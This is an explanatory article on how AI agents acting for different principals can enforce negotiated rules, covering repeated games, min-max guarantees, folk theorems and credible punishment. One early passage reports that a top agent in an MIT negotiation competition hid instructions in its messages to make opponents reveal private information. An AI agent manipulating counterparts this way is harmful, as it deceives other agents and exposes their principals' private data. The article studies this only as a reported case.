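# Punishment and enforcement in rules negotiated among AI agents

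## Rules agreed between agents with different principals

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation whose interests it is meant to serve. Agents with different principals meet in shared settings such as marketplaces, codebases and computer networks. A negotiated rule is a limit on their conduct that these agents agree on before they act. For example, two firms' agents might agree that neither will send more than a thousand queries an hour to a database that both firms use.

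Such a rule goes through four steps: bargaining, conduct, observation and sanction. The agents first bargain over how many queries an agent may send, for how long, and what happens if it sends more. Each agent then complies with the rule or violates it. The database's log or the slowness of the service gives each agent some evidence of what the other did. Finally, the violator suffers a loss, if anyone or anything imposes one. Each step depends on the ones after it. An agent has less reason to comply if it expects no sanction, and little reason to bargain for the rule at all if it expects the other agent to violate it.

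In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues expected that machine agents would often act on behalf of particular humans. They named commitments, institutions, understanding and communication as the capabilities that cooperation would require. This was a research agenda at the time, but companies have since begun to let agents make deals over real goods.

### Agents that already bargain for separate people

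The clearest example is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment the company ran with its own staff in December 2025. Its model Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to buy and sell. A separate Claude agent then negotiated for each of them in a shared chat channel, with a budget of $100. No human approved any deal. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods, which included snowboards and ping-pong balls. In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees in six offices. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports 201 participants.

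The buyers and sellers in these markets were coworkers. A seller who kept the snowboard after selling it would have had to face the buyer at work, so the deals needed no penalty for breaking them. Agents acting for strangers can behave worse, even before a deal is made. Clubic reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in a competition at MIT. One of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that pushed its opponent to reveal private information.

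Problems also grow when agents need time to do what they agreed to do. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) describes two firms whose agents work together on a software project. Each agent can put in high or low effort, or contribute nothing and still benefit from what the other builds. If neither firm can observe or enforce effort, each agent does better by leaving the work to the other, so a promise to work hard needs some support beyond the promise itself.

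### Why promises between agents may have weak support

People who make promises usually have a stable identity, a reputation, and courts that can enforce their promises. All three depend on connecting an act to someone who will still be there to bear the consequences. For AI agents, that connection can fail at several points.

*AI Identity* (2026) notes that anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run many instances of it at once, and that agents by default keep no memory between sessions. The same model can also give different outputs to the same input, so a credential that proves an agent's identity cannot guarantee what it will do. A corporation must register any subsidiary it sets up, but according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent can currently create other agents with no registration and no record of the legal authority under which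 each one acts.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties every action of an AI to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identification sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. The distinction matters for punishment because a sanction deters only if it falls on the agent that broke the rule or on someone who controls that agent. If it falls on a different AI, the violator loses nothing. Fining the principal avoids this problem if the principal can foresee and steer what the agent does. Arbel and colleagues doubt that principals always can, and also argue for sanctions that impede the AI's own goals.

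Reputation has the same weakness. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) treats promises between agents as "cheap talk", meaning statements that are free to make and bind nobody, because operators can start and end agents at will. In the model in *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), a good record attracts business, but an agent can at any point cheat its current customers, abandon its damaged name and start again from a worse position. An agent does better by staying honest only if the value of the record it would lose, plus the direct cost of coming back, exceeds what it can gain by cheating. A better record brings in more business, so it raises both what the agent would lose and what it could gain by cheating.

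Reliable records of past conduct could help enforce rules between agents. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that institutions which keep such records let future trading partners punish a violator they have never met. But they add that AI agents lack identity and registration systems and might erase or falsify their records. They cite a theoretical result by Pei (2025) that cooperation among long-lived players always breaks down when players can manipulate their records.

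*AI Identity* finds that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents, and Anthropic concluded after its market experiment that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf do not exist yet. Ordinary law still applies when an agent signs an agreement, but it fits badly. Hadfield and Koh explain that few legal regimes hold people liable for what they could not foresee or avoid, and that a principal normally answers only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. An instruction as broad as "go make $1 million" leaves that authority very vague. Hadfield and Koh see two options, which are to register every agent to a legally accountable human or organisation, or to give agents legal personhood and assets that a court can seize. Arbel and colleagues propose combining the two in a company that humans own and AIs run.

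How weak the supports are depends on the setting. A platform that checks its users' identity, keeps their histories and can exclude them gives an agent's name some permanence. Software agents may even be able to make commitments that people cannot. Hadfield and Koh mention agents that read each other's source code and act on what they find. But an agent that meets an unknown counterpart on an open network cannot count on any of this, so its principal has reason to want enforcement written into the agreement.

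### Three kinds of enforcement

The word "enforcement" covers three different things, and an argument about one of them often fails for the others.

The simplest punishment is withdrawal of cooperation, in which the injured agent stops complying with the agreement or stops dealing with the violator. This requires no special power and no clause in the agreement. Economists call an arrangement that rests on this threat a relational contract, an informal understanding that holds because both sides value their future relationship. The violator can lose no more than that future relationship was worth to it, and the agent that withdraws usually gives up its own share of the gains.

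Costly punishment is an action that lowers another agent's payoff and also lowers the punishing agent's own. In the database example, an agent might spend an hour of computing time on a complaint that gets the violator's access cut for a week. Such punishment can leave the violator worse off than if the two had never cooperated. But the agent has to decide whether to punish after the violation has already happened, when punishing would still lower its own payoff.

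A penalty clause in an agreement attaches a loss to a violation and is carried out automatically or by a third party, so the wronged agent does not have to decide whether to punish. In one of the contracts that Wyse and colleagues tested, an agent that could not deliver what it had promised scored zero for the whole game. Blockchain markets use deposits that an agent forfeits for misconduct, and Gatta and colleagues find that a larger deposit may deter cheating but makes honest business more expensive. Whatever enforces the clause must be able to detect a violation and must hold something that the violator can lose.

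### The vocabulary of games

Game theory describes situations in which the result for each agent depends on what the others do. It needs only a few terms here.

- A payoff is a number that says how good an outcome is for an agent: a deal that saves the principal $3 may count as a payoff of 3.
- A best response is the action that gives an agent its highest payoff, given what the others do: if everyone else drives on the right, it is to drive on the right.
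- An equilibrium is a set of strategies, or complete plans of action, from which no agent gains by departing alone: everyone driving on the right is one, and everyone driving on the left is another.
- A repeated game is the same game played round after round by agents that can react to the past: a buyer and a supplier who trade every week are in one.
- The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the next round's payoff counts against this round's: at 0.9, a payoff of 3 next week counts as 2.7 today.

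A low discount factor can represent impatience or a real chance that there will be no next round. The second interpretation is often more natural for agents that an operator may shut down tomorrow.

This section makes the simplifying assumption that each agent pursues its principal's interests, which the payoffs measure. Hadfield and Koh warn that nobody can be sure what AI agents are optimising. Even an agent that tries to serve its principal may know little about what its principal wants. In Anthropic's book market, after a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs of books.

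### A game of compliance and violation

Two agents, A and B, have agreed on a rule. Each now either complies with it or violates it, without knowing what the other is doing. This game is the running example from here on. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A violates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by violating. If B violates, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by violating. A therefore does better by violating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium of a single round is for both to violate and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they agreed on.

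This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it also meets Huang and colleagues' definition of a strict social dilemma. Every switch from violation to compliance raises the sum of the payoffs, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 6. Both agents prefer joint compliance to joint violation, but each still gains by violating. The agreement doesn't change the payoffs, so it gives neither agent a reason to comply.

Repeated play can give agents a reason to comply. Suppose the two agents play repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.9, and each stops complying for good once the other has violated. A violator gets 4 instead of 3 in the current round, a gain of 1. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 3, and these losses of 2 have a discounted total of 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 18, so violating leaves the agent worse off.

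The calculation assumes that the violator must keep its old name. Suppose instead that it can give up *c* of its payoff to take a new name and find a new partner that complies with newcomers. It can then violate in every round and earn 4 − *c* each time. If *c* is less than 1, this is more than the 3 it would earn by complying. Partners can respond by distrusting newcomers for a while, but this also hurts honest newcomers.

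### Adding a punishment stage

Now suppose the agents can punish each other within the round. After both have acted and seen what the other did, either agent may give up 0.5 to make the other lose 3. Nobody receives the 3.

In theory, this punishment is large enough to deter violations. If A complies and B violates, B has 4 and A has 0. If A then punishes B, B falls to 1, which is less than the 3 it would have had by complying, so an agent that was sure of being punished would comply.

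But in a single round A would not punish B. When A decides, B has already violated the rule and A has already received 0. Punishing B would lower that to −0.5 and gain A nothing, since there is no later round in which B might behave better. Whatever the agents did before, and whether or not the other agent is about to punish, an agent that punishes ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had not. Two agents that reason this way expect no punishment, so their payoffs are again those in the original table, and both violate the rule.

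Suppose that both agents adopt the plan "comply, and punish if the other violates". Neither gains by departing alone, because a violator would end up with 1 instead of 3, and as long as both comply, neither loses the 0.5 that punishing would take. The plan is therefore an equilibrium, but only because neither agent has to carry out its threat, which it would then prefer to drop. Game theorists call such a threat not credible. Even so, the option to punish changes the game, because it lowers the payoff that an agent can guarantee itself if the other is determined to harm it.

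## How a punishment option lowers what an agent can guarantee itself

An agent that bargains over a rule needs to know how badly the other agents could treat it. Game theorists measure this with the agent's min-max value, or guarantee, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In a repeated game, an agent that expects less than its guarantee from an agreement does better by abandoning it, so the guarantee limits what the agreement can require. Giving the other agents a way to punish the agent can lower its guarantee, which allows the agreement to require more of it.

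### The min-max and max-min values

Write u(a, b) for A's payoff when A plays strategy a and B plays strategy b. To find A's guarantee, take each strategy that B could choose and note the highest payoff that A could get against it. The guarantee is the lowest of these payoffs:

guarantee = min over b of [ max over a of u(a, b) ]

The max-min value, or security level, reverses the order. Take each of A's own strategies and note the lowest payoff that B could leave it with. The security level is the highest of these payoffs:

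security level = max over a of [ min over b of u(a, b) ]

In the min-max calculation, A knows B's strategy and responds to it, while in the max-min calculation, A must choose without knowing it. Knowing more cannot hurt A here, so its security level (max-min) is never higher than its guarantee (min-max).

In the game of matching pennies, a player's guarantee and its security level differ if neither player may choose at random. A and B each show heads or tails, and A wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If A knows which side B will show, it can always match it, so A's guarantee is 1. If A has to choose first and B knows the choice, B can always avoid a match, so A's security level is −1. If both may toss their coins, both values are 0, because B can toss its coin to hold A to 0 on average whatever A does, and A can secure an average of 0 by tossing its own. Manea (2016), in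 *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, uses this game to show why the definition of the guarantee should let opponents randomise.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two values are equal when there are two agents, each has finitely many actions, and both may randomise. Each agent in such a negotiation therefore has a single worst-case value.

### Several agents against one

With three or more agents, the worst case also depends on whether A's opponents can coordinate their random choices. Suppose A runs a job every hour on one of two servers. B and C can each flood one server with requests. A server goes down only if both flood it, and A loses 1 if its own server goes down. If B and C each toss a coin to pick a server, they both pick A's a quarter of the time, so A loses 0.25 on average. If they instead share one coin toss that A cannot see, they always pick the same server, and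 A loses 0.5 on average. A's guarantee is therefore −0.25 when its opponents randomise separately and −0.5 when they coordinate.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in a footnote to *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that two or more opponents may push an agent's payoff lower if they use a random device whose result the agent doesn't see. They exclude such devices, as did the rest of the literature at the time.

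A's security level is the same in both cases. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) explains that, for any fixed strategy of A's, some single joint action is at least as bad for A as any random mixture of joint actions, because a mixture gives A an average of what the separate actions would give it. B and C can agree on that action in advance without a shared coin. In the server example, A can do no better than toss a coin itself, and it then loses 0.5 on average if B and C always attack the same server. The security level equals what A can guarantee itself against a coordinated group, because such a group acts like one opponent and von Neumann's theorem applies. A's guarantee may be higher against opponents that randomise separately.

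The gap can be very large. The server example is a small case of a game in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016), in which a team scores only if all its members and their adversary pick the same action. With four team members and ten actions, a coordinated team scores one time in ten, compared with one time in ten thousand if its members randomise separately. But in the paper's randomly generated games with three to five players, coordination usually added little. It raised the team's payoff by about 15% in three-player games with many actions.

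Software agents can coordinate in this way without a private channel. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) describes a strategy in which the agents first play an agreed sequence of actions. If one agent departs from it, the others send each other an encrypted random number through their moves in the game. They all use this number to compute the same series of seemingly random choices, which they then play against the violator. The violator sees every move but cannot predict the next one unless it has the computing power to break the encryption. Instances of a model under one operator could start with the same secret number. An agent that faces several others should therefore plan with the lower value, which assumes that they coordinate. That value is also much easier to compute. A standard method called linear programming finds it, whereas Basilico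 and colleagues cite proofs that the value against separate opponents is hard to approximate even with only three players.

### How a new action changes the guarantee

If A's opponents gain a new action, such as the option to punish A, A's guarantee falls or stays the same. It rises or stays the same if A itself gains a new action.

For each strategy b of the others, let g(b) be the highest payoff that A can reach against it. A's guarantee is the smallest g(b). When the others gain an action, they have more strategies to choose from and g(b) stays the same for the old ones, so the smallest g(b) falls or stays the same. When A gains an action, it has more replies to every b, so each g(b) rises or stays the same, and the smallest therefore cannot fall.

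The proof assumes that the new action is optional and does not change the payoffs from the old actions. It therefore covers a punishment that an agent may choose to carry out, but not a fine that executes automatically, because the fine changes the payoff of an action that A already had.

In the punishment stage of the running game, each agent can take a new action that lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and the other agent's by 3. The table shows A's best reply to each of several plans B could adopt for a round.

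| B's plan | A's best reply | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Comply and never punish | Violate | 4 |
| Comply and punish A if it violates | Comply | 3 |
| Comply and always punish | Violate | 1 |
| Violate and never punish | Violate | 1 |
| Violate and punish A if it violates | Comply | 0 |
| Violate and always punish | Violate | −2 |

Without the punishment stage, the worst B can do to A is violate, and A can still guarantee itself 1 by violating too. With the punishment stage, the worst B can do is violate and always punish, whichever action A chooses. A then gets 0 − 3 = −3 if it complies and 1 − 3 = −2 if it violates, so its guarantee falls to −2. Because the game is symmetric, B's guarantee also falls from 1 to −2.

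A's own power to punish does not raise its guarantee, because punishing B lowers A's payoff by another 0.5 and does not undo the loss of 3. If A could instead block B's punishment at a loss of 1, it could violate and block, which would raise its guarantee from −2 to 0. Whether an agreement that gives both sides more powers makes an agent safer depends on whether those powers protect it or only let it retaliate.

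The calculation also leaves out what B loses by punishing A. While B holds A to −2, B earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 a round, less than the 1 it would get if both agents violated and neither punished. A's guarantee is based on what B can do to A, which B may not want to do.

### The Nash folk theorem

Guarantees matter most in repeated games, because there the agents can make future treatment depend on past conduct. To compare plans that run forever, game theorists use the average payoff. It weights each round by the discount factor δ and scales the weights so that they add up to 1:

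average payoff = (1 − δ) × (payoff now + δ × payoff next round + δ² × payoff after that + …)

An agent that gets 3 in every round has an average payoff of 3, whatever its discount factor.

An outcome is feasible if the agents can produce it by playing some combination of actions over time. In the running game, A and B could take turns violating, which would give two patient agents an average of about 2 each. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every agent at least what it can guarantee itself.

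No equilibrium can give an agent less than its guarantee. Each agent's equilibrium strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, and an agent could always earn at least its guarantee by responding to those strategies as well as possible in each separate round. Manea adds an exception for opponents that act on shared private information. They can push the agent down to the lower value that a coordinated group can impose.

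The Nash folk theorem is the converse. For any feasible outcome that gives every agent strictly more than its guarantee, the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium with that outcome if the agents are patient enough. "Nash" refers to the ordinary notion of equilibrium, and the theorem is called "folk" because game theorists knew the result long before anyone published it.

Fudenberg and Maskin's proof constructs an equilibrium in which every agent plays its part in the target outcome as long as everyone else does. If one agent departs, the others switch permanently to the strategy that holds that agent to the payoff it can guarantee itself. If several agents depart in the same round, the others can ignore it, because an equilibrium only has to withstand agents that depart alone.

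It remains to check that departing doesn't pay. Let v be the agent's payoff in the target outcome, g its guarantee, and d the most it can get in the round in which it departs. For simplicity, suppose that the agents take the same actions in every round of the target outcome. An agent that stays gets an average of v. An agent that departs gets d once and at most g in every later round, which comes to an average of at most

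(1 − δ) × d + δ × g

Staying is at least as good if δ ≥ (d − v) / (d − g). Because v is larger than g, the fraction is smaller than 1, so some discount factor below 1 satisfies this condition. If the target outcome alternates between different actions, the condition changes a little from round to round, but sufficiently patient agents still meet it.

For joint compliance in the running game, v is 3 and d is 4. Without the punishment stage, g is 1, and the agents need a discount factor of at least 1/3 to sustain compliance. Adding the stage lowers g to −2, which reduces the minimum discount factor to 1/6.

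This proof does not establish whether the other agents would spend the rest of the game punishing. Fudenberg and Maskin note that punishing may not be in their interest. Subgame perfection, a stricter notion of equilibrium, requires that it be in their interest.

### An agent that complies while the other violates

The theorem covers unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. If A complies in every round and B violates in every round, A gets 0 and B gets 4.

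Without the punishment stage, this cannot happen in any equilibrium, however patient the agents are, because A can get at least 1 in every round by violating and so would not accept an average of 0. Some exploitation is still possible. A may comply in every round while B violates in almost two rounds out of three, because A's average is then just above 3 × 1/3 = 1, the amount it can guarantee itself. B's average is about 3.67.

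With the punishment stage, A's guarantee is −2, and B can violate in every round. Suppose B does so and, once A has violated, also punishes A in every later round. If A violates, it gains 1 in that round and then gets at best −2 in every later round, which totals −18 at a discount factor of 0.9. Complying forever gives A 0, so it complies. B already gets 4, the highest payoff in the game, so it has no reason to change its plan.

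B could also punish A in the same round as the violation. A would then immediately get −2 instead of 0, so the threat would work even on an agent that didn't care about the future.

The outcome here is unfair because B breaks the rule they both agreed on and A never punishes B for it. B punishes A only for violating that same rule, so B's punishments, viewed alone, look like ordinary enforcement. A clause allows this outcome if it lets each party punish violations but doesn't settle what happens when the punisher is also a violator.

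A lower guarantee also allows stable outcomes that are bad for both agents. Suppose A and B violate the rule in every round and punish each other in every second round. Each gets 1 − 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 in a round with punishment and 1 in a round without it, so patient agents average about −0.75. Both would be better off without the rule. But if each threatens to punish in every round once the other deviates from this pattern, an agent that deviates alone would average about −2, so neither gains by doing so.

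Some of the new equilibria are good. Agents with a discount factor of 0.2 are too impatient to sustain joint compliance when the only threat is to stop complying, but they can sustain it with the punishment stage. Punishment can also sustain an efficient rule that makes one agent worse off. Suppose a new rule would save B 10 in every round but leave A with 0 instead of the 1 it gets from joint violation. B's gain far exceeds A's loss, but without punishment A would reject the rule unless B compensated it. With punishment, A might comply without compensation.

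The harshness of the threat determines which of these outcomes an agreement can reach. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language-model agents in social dilemmas, includes a theorem about a milder threat, that of returning to an equilibrium of the single-round game. With this threat, sufficiently patient agents can sustain any outcome that every agent prefers to that equilibrium. In the running game, the agents would return to joint violation without punishment, which gives 1 each. This threat can sustain joint compliance but not the outcome in which A gets 0, because A would be better off with the threatened payoff of 1. *CoopEval* describes its theorem as weaker than the full folk theorems, but the milder threat is safer for an agent in A's position to write into an agreement.

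### The Hell thought experiment

*Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (jessicata, 2023), a dialogue on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, illustrates bad equilibria with 100 imaginary prisoners in cages. Each prisoner has a dial that it can set anywhere from 30 to 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of all the dials. A round lasts ten seconds. The heat never kills anyone, and each prisoner's payoff is the negative of the temperature. All the prisoners therefore want it to be cooler, and any prisoner that turns its dial down makes it slightly cooler for everyone.

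In a single round, each prisoner would set its dial to 30 whatever the others did. In the repeated game, 99 degrees can be an equilibrium. All prisoners start at 99. If anyone sets its dial below the expected number, everyone is expected to play 100 in the next round, and otherwise 99.

A prisoner that turns its dial from 99 down to 30 lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees for one round, but the next round is then 100 degrees instead of 99. If the prisoner gives the next round more than 0.69 times the weight of the current one, it is better off leaving its dial at 99.

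The result agrees with the folk theorem. If the other 99 prisoners all play 100, the last prisoner does best by playing 30, which makes the temperature 99.3. A prisoner can therefore guarantee itself only −99.3, slightly worse than the −99 it gets at 99 degrees. If the dials went up only to 40, the guarantee would be −39.9, and no equilibrium could be hotter than 39.9 degrees on average. Removing the most harmful actions rules out the worst equilibria, the reverse of the general effect of adding new actions.

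Each prisoner has a reason to help punish another for cooling the room if it expects the others to do so, although readers of the dialogue found this hard to believe. In a round in which everyone else plays 100, a prisoner that plays 30 cools the room by 0.7 degrees, but it causes another round at 100, making the next round 1 degree hotter than it would otherwise be. Joining in ends the punishment sooner, but this incentive depends on the punishment being short. *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"*, a follow-up post that sets out the argument more plainly, uses a version in which everyone plays 100 forever after a departure. That is still an equilibrium, but once the punishment has begun nothing worse can follow, so each prisoner would then do better to play 30.

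The dialogue's moral is that punishment is useless. One of its two characters argues that agents in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation without any special punishment, so the option to punish adds only bad equilibria. This is roughly right for two patient agents that want a symmetric outcome. It fails for impatient agents, and for agents that can escape the loss of a relationship by changing their names, because such agents may comply only if they can be punished immediately.

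Commenters on the follow-up post also objected that the prisoners punish helpful behaviour, and one of them asked for an example where punishing harmful behaviour has bad results. The exploitation of A in the running game is one, since B punishes only violations.

### Which equilibrium agents would reach

The folk theorem establishes that an equilibrium exists but gives no reason to expect agents to reach it. For every equilibrium at 99 degrees there is another at 31, which is why the follow-up post calls folk theorems neutral between good and bad outcomes. A prisoner plays 99 only because it expects everyone else to punish it for playing anything else, and the dialogue does not explain where that expectation would come from.

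One commenter tested this with a simulation. The simulated prisoners chose among four strategies: always play 30, always play 100, play at random, or follow the plan that keeps the room at 99. At each step, a prisoner kept its strategy with probability 7/8 and otherwise picked a new one, favoring strategies that had earned more. In all ten runs, every prisoner ended up playing 30 within 10,000 steps. The prisoners started with random strategies, so the simulation tested only whether they would fall into the bad equilibrium. Another commenter asked how long they would take to escape if they all started in it, which is more relevant when agents inherit a rule from an existing agreement.

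A single stubborn prisoner may be enough to disrupt the bad equilibrium. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a reply to the dialogue, considers a prisoner who plays 30 in every round regardless of what the others do. The others are then supposed to play 100 forever. Since they can't raise the temperature any further, none of them has a reason to continue, and they may as well play 30 too. Two prisoners who cooperate can benefit without waiting for the others to give up. If both play 30 while the other 98 play 100, the temperature is 98.6, which is better for them than 99.

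The same reply proposes a more robust version, in which the prisoners start at a lower temperature and raise their dials by one degree for each prisoner that deviated in the previous round. If they start at 89 and ten prisoners permanently refuse, the rest move to 99 and the temperature settles at 92.1, which leaves the ten worse off than before. At least sixteen would have to refuse together to bring the long-run temperature below 89. A less extreme bad outcome can be much harder to escape because the agents still have room to increase the punishment.

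Game theorists have tried to rule out bad equilibria by considering groups of players who change strategy together. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. A comment under *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* notes that the prisoners' game has a strong equilibrium at 30 degrees and that the one at 99 degrees is not strong, but that many games have no strong equilibrium.

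Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, use a less demanding test. In their model, a group can agree to depart in the current round but cannot commit to its later actions. If all agents have the same interests, as the prisoners do, only the best outcome passes the test. To see why, let w be the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium that passes. All the prisoners together could play 30 now, which gives −30, and get at least w afterwards. They refrain from this only if w is at least (1 − δ) × (−30) + δ × w, which requires w to be at least −30. The prisoners would therefore never stay at 99 degrees.

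This escape depends on the interests being identical. If no two agents have the same preferences, Ali and Liu prove that patient agents can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its guarantee, even when groups can depart together. The prisoners would meet this condition if each cared very slightly about the position of its own dial. To deter each possible group from departing, the agents pick one of its members as a scapegoat and punish only that member. A group needs the consent of all its members, so it can't form if one of them expects to lose.

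Ali and Liu illustrate this with three students who choose each month which two of them will share a room. Ann and Bella live together, and Carol is left out. Bella gets 2 a month living with Ann, 3 living with Carol, and 1 living alone. Carol would also gain by moving in with Bella. But if they move in together, Ann and Carol will share the room from the next month on, and Bella will be alone. Bella therefore stays with Ann if her discount factor is at least 1/2, although the threat does not deter Carol.

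The agents in the running game also have different interests, so being able to depart together does not by itself prevent bad equilibria. It does not help A when B exploits A, because B gets 4 and would gain nothing from any joint departure. Agents that can talk might do better than those in Ali and Liu's model, which assumes that a group cannot change what everyone expects to happen later. Ali and Liu also find that a group becomes much harder to split if its members can pay each other in secret, because they can then compensate the scapegoat.

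AI agents may also share interests because one company's model directs them all. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) study companies whose models instruct many clients, which then meet at random in a game. They treat each company as one player that wants its clients to do well in total, and they assume that the clients follow its instructions. Under these assumptions they prove a folk theorem: the companies can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it can guarantee itself. They can do so in an approximate equilibrium, where no company could gain more than a very small amount by deviating. This holds even though the clients cannot tell which company's model instructed their opponents.

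Such a company can guarantee much more than a single agent can. Suppose a company instructs 90% of the agents in each role of the running game, without the punishment stage. If it tells them all to comply, they get 3 in the 90% of their matches that are against each other and at least 0 in the rest. The company can thus guarantee its clients an average of 2.7, whereas an agent on its own can guarantee itself only 1. This guarantee covers the average and not each client, since a client that meets an outsider may comply and get 0. Shaki and colleagues describe this as a possible future, because today's models mostly try to give each user a useful answer, regardless of how their users do as a group.

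## When a threat to punish is credible

In the running game, punishing a violation lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5 and undoes none of the harm. A threat to punish is credible, or subgame-perfect, if the agent would still want to carry it out when the moment came. More exactly, the agents' strategies must form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that are never reached if every agent follows its strategy. To check this, it is enough to confirm that no agent could gain at any point by departing from its strategy once and then returning to it.

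The permanent punishments in the proof of the Nash folk theorem are often not credible. In the running game, B would earn more by merely violating than by holding A to −2 forever. The threat becomes credible only if B loses something by stopping the punishment.

### What the punisher stands to lose

In the simplest credible threat, both agents respond to a violation by violating in every later round, without using the punishment stage. Joint violation is the equilibrium of a single round, so neither agent can gain by departing from it, however patient it is. As before, the threat deters violations when the discount factor δ is at least 1/3. At 1/3, the immediate gain of 1 from a violation equals the discounted total of losing 2 in every later round, which is 2δ / (1 − δ).

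Punishment that lowers the punisher's own payoff can protect the rule among less patient agents, as long as failing to punish has consequences for the lenient agent. Suppose both agents comply. If one violates alone, the other gives up 0.5 of its own payoff to punish it in the same round, and both comply again from the next round. If the other agent fails to punish, both violate from then on.

A violator would end the round with 4 − 3 = 1 instead of 3, so the punishment deters even an agent that cares nothing about the future. Only the victim needs patience. It pays 0.5 now to save an agreement that is worth 2 a round more than joint violation, and it is willing to do so if

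0.5 ≤ 2δ / (1 − δ)

which holds from a discount factor of 1/5.

The same device can protect the exploitation outcome, in which B violates in every round and A complies. If A violates too, B pays 0.5 to punish it and the old pattern resumes. If B lets A's violation pass, both violate for good. A complies, because violating would give it 1 − 3 = −2 instead of 0. B gets 4 a round from the arrangement and would get 1 without it, so it is willing to punish if

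0.5 ≤ 3δ / (1 − δ)

which holds from a discount factor of 1/7.

With discount factors between 1/7 and 1/5, this device can therefore sustain exploitation but not joint compliance. B's threat is more credible than an honest victim's because B has more to lose if the arrangement ends. A's payoff would rise from 0 to 1 if the arrangement ended, but only B can end it, by being lenient.

### Rewarding the punishers

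The threats above rely on joint violation being an equilibrium that both agents, or at least the punisher, want to avoid. Other games may have no such equilibrium. Early proofs for agents that do not discount the future used a chain of punishments instead. The other agents punish a deviator just long enough to cancel its gain, then punish anyone who failed to take part, then anyone who failed to punish that agent, and so on.

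Fudenberg and Maskin show that this chain can break when agents discount the future. In their example, the punisher gets −2 a round while the deviator gets 0. Only a threat of something worse can make the punisher accept this, so each punishment in the chain has to last longer than the one before. But distant rounds count for little, so making a punishment longer eventually makes it almost no more severe.

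Their own solution adds a reward for punishing. It has three phases:

1. Cooperate: every agent plays its part in the target outcome. If one agent departs alone, the others start to punish it.
2. Punish: the others hold the deviator to its guarantee for a fixed number of rounds, long enough to cancel its gain.
3. Reward: from then on, the agents play a new outcome. It gives the deviator less than the target did. It gives every punisher a small bonus on top of what that agent would have received here as the deviator.

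If any agent departs during the second or third phase, the punishment phase starts again with that agent as its target.

The deviator has no reason to resist its punishment, because its guarantee is already the best it can get against the others' actions, and resisting would only postpone the third phase. A punisher that refuses to take part avoids a few rounds of losses, but it then becomes the target and loses its bonus in every later round. If the agents are patient enough, even a tiny permanent bonus outweighs a loss that lasts a fixed number of rounds.

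This argument proves the perfect folk theorem. Patient agents can use credible threats to sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its guarantee. This holds for two agents, and for more than two if the game meets a condition called full dimensionality. Requiring credibility therefore does not rule out the unfair outcomes that the Nash folk theorem allows.

Full dimensionality means that the set of feasible payoffs above the guarantees has as many dimensions as there are agents. With three agents, the set must be a solid rather than a flat surface or a line. The agents can then raise or lower any one agent's payoff without changing the others'. They need to be able to do this to reward the punishers without also rewarding the deviator.

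Two agents don't need the condition, because they can hold each other to their guarantees at the same time. After any departure, both punish in this way for some rounds and then return to the target outcome. If either doesn't do its part, the punishment starts again.

In the running game, the threat of one bad round is enough to deter violations. In that round both agents violate and punish, so each gets −2.5 instead of 3. An agent that violates gains 1 now and loses 5.5 in the next round, so the threat deters it if its discount factor is at least 2/11, or about 0.18. In the bad round, an agent that declines to punish gains 0.5 but has to go through another such round, so it will punish if its discount factor is at least 1/11. A threat of two bad rounds would be harsher but less credible. Compliance would resume later, so the agents would carry out the first bad round only if their discount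 factor were at least about 0.30.

### Agents with identical payoffs

Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which three agents cannot reward the punishers separately. Each agent picks one of two options. If all three pick the same one, each gets 1, and otherwise each gets 0. Two agents can hold the third to 0 by picking different options, so the most it can guarantee itself is 0. But no credible plan can give the agents an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are.

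To see why, let w be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. In any round, at least two agents each pick the same option with a probability of at least 1/2. If the third agent picks that option too, all three match with a probability of at least 1/4, so the third agent can expect at least 1/4 in that round and at least w afterwards. An agent in the worst equilibrium must not gain by doing this, so w must be at least (1 − δ)/4 + δw, which means that w is at least 1/4. A threat of a lower payoff isn't credible because every agent that helped to impose it would suffer as much as the deviator, and any later reward for those agents would also reward the deviator.

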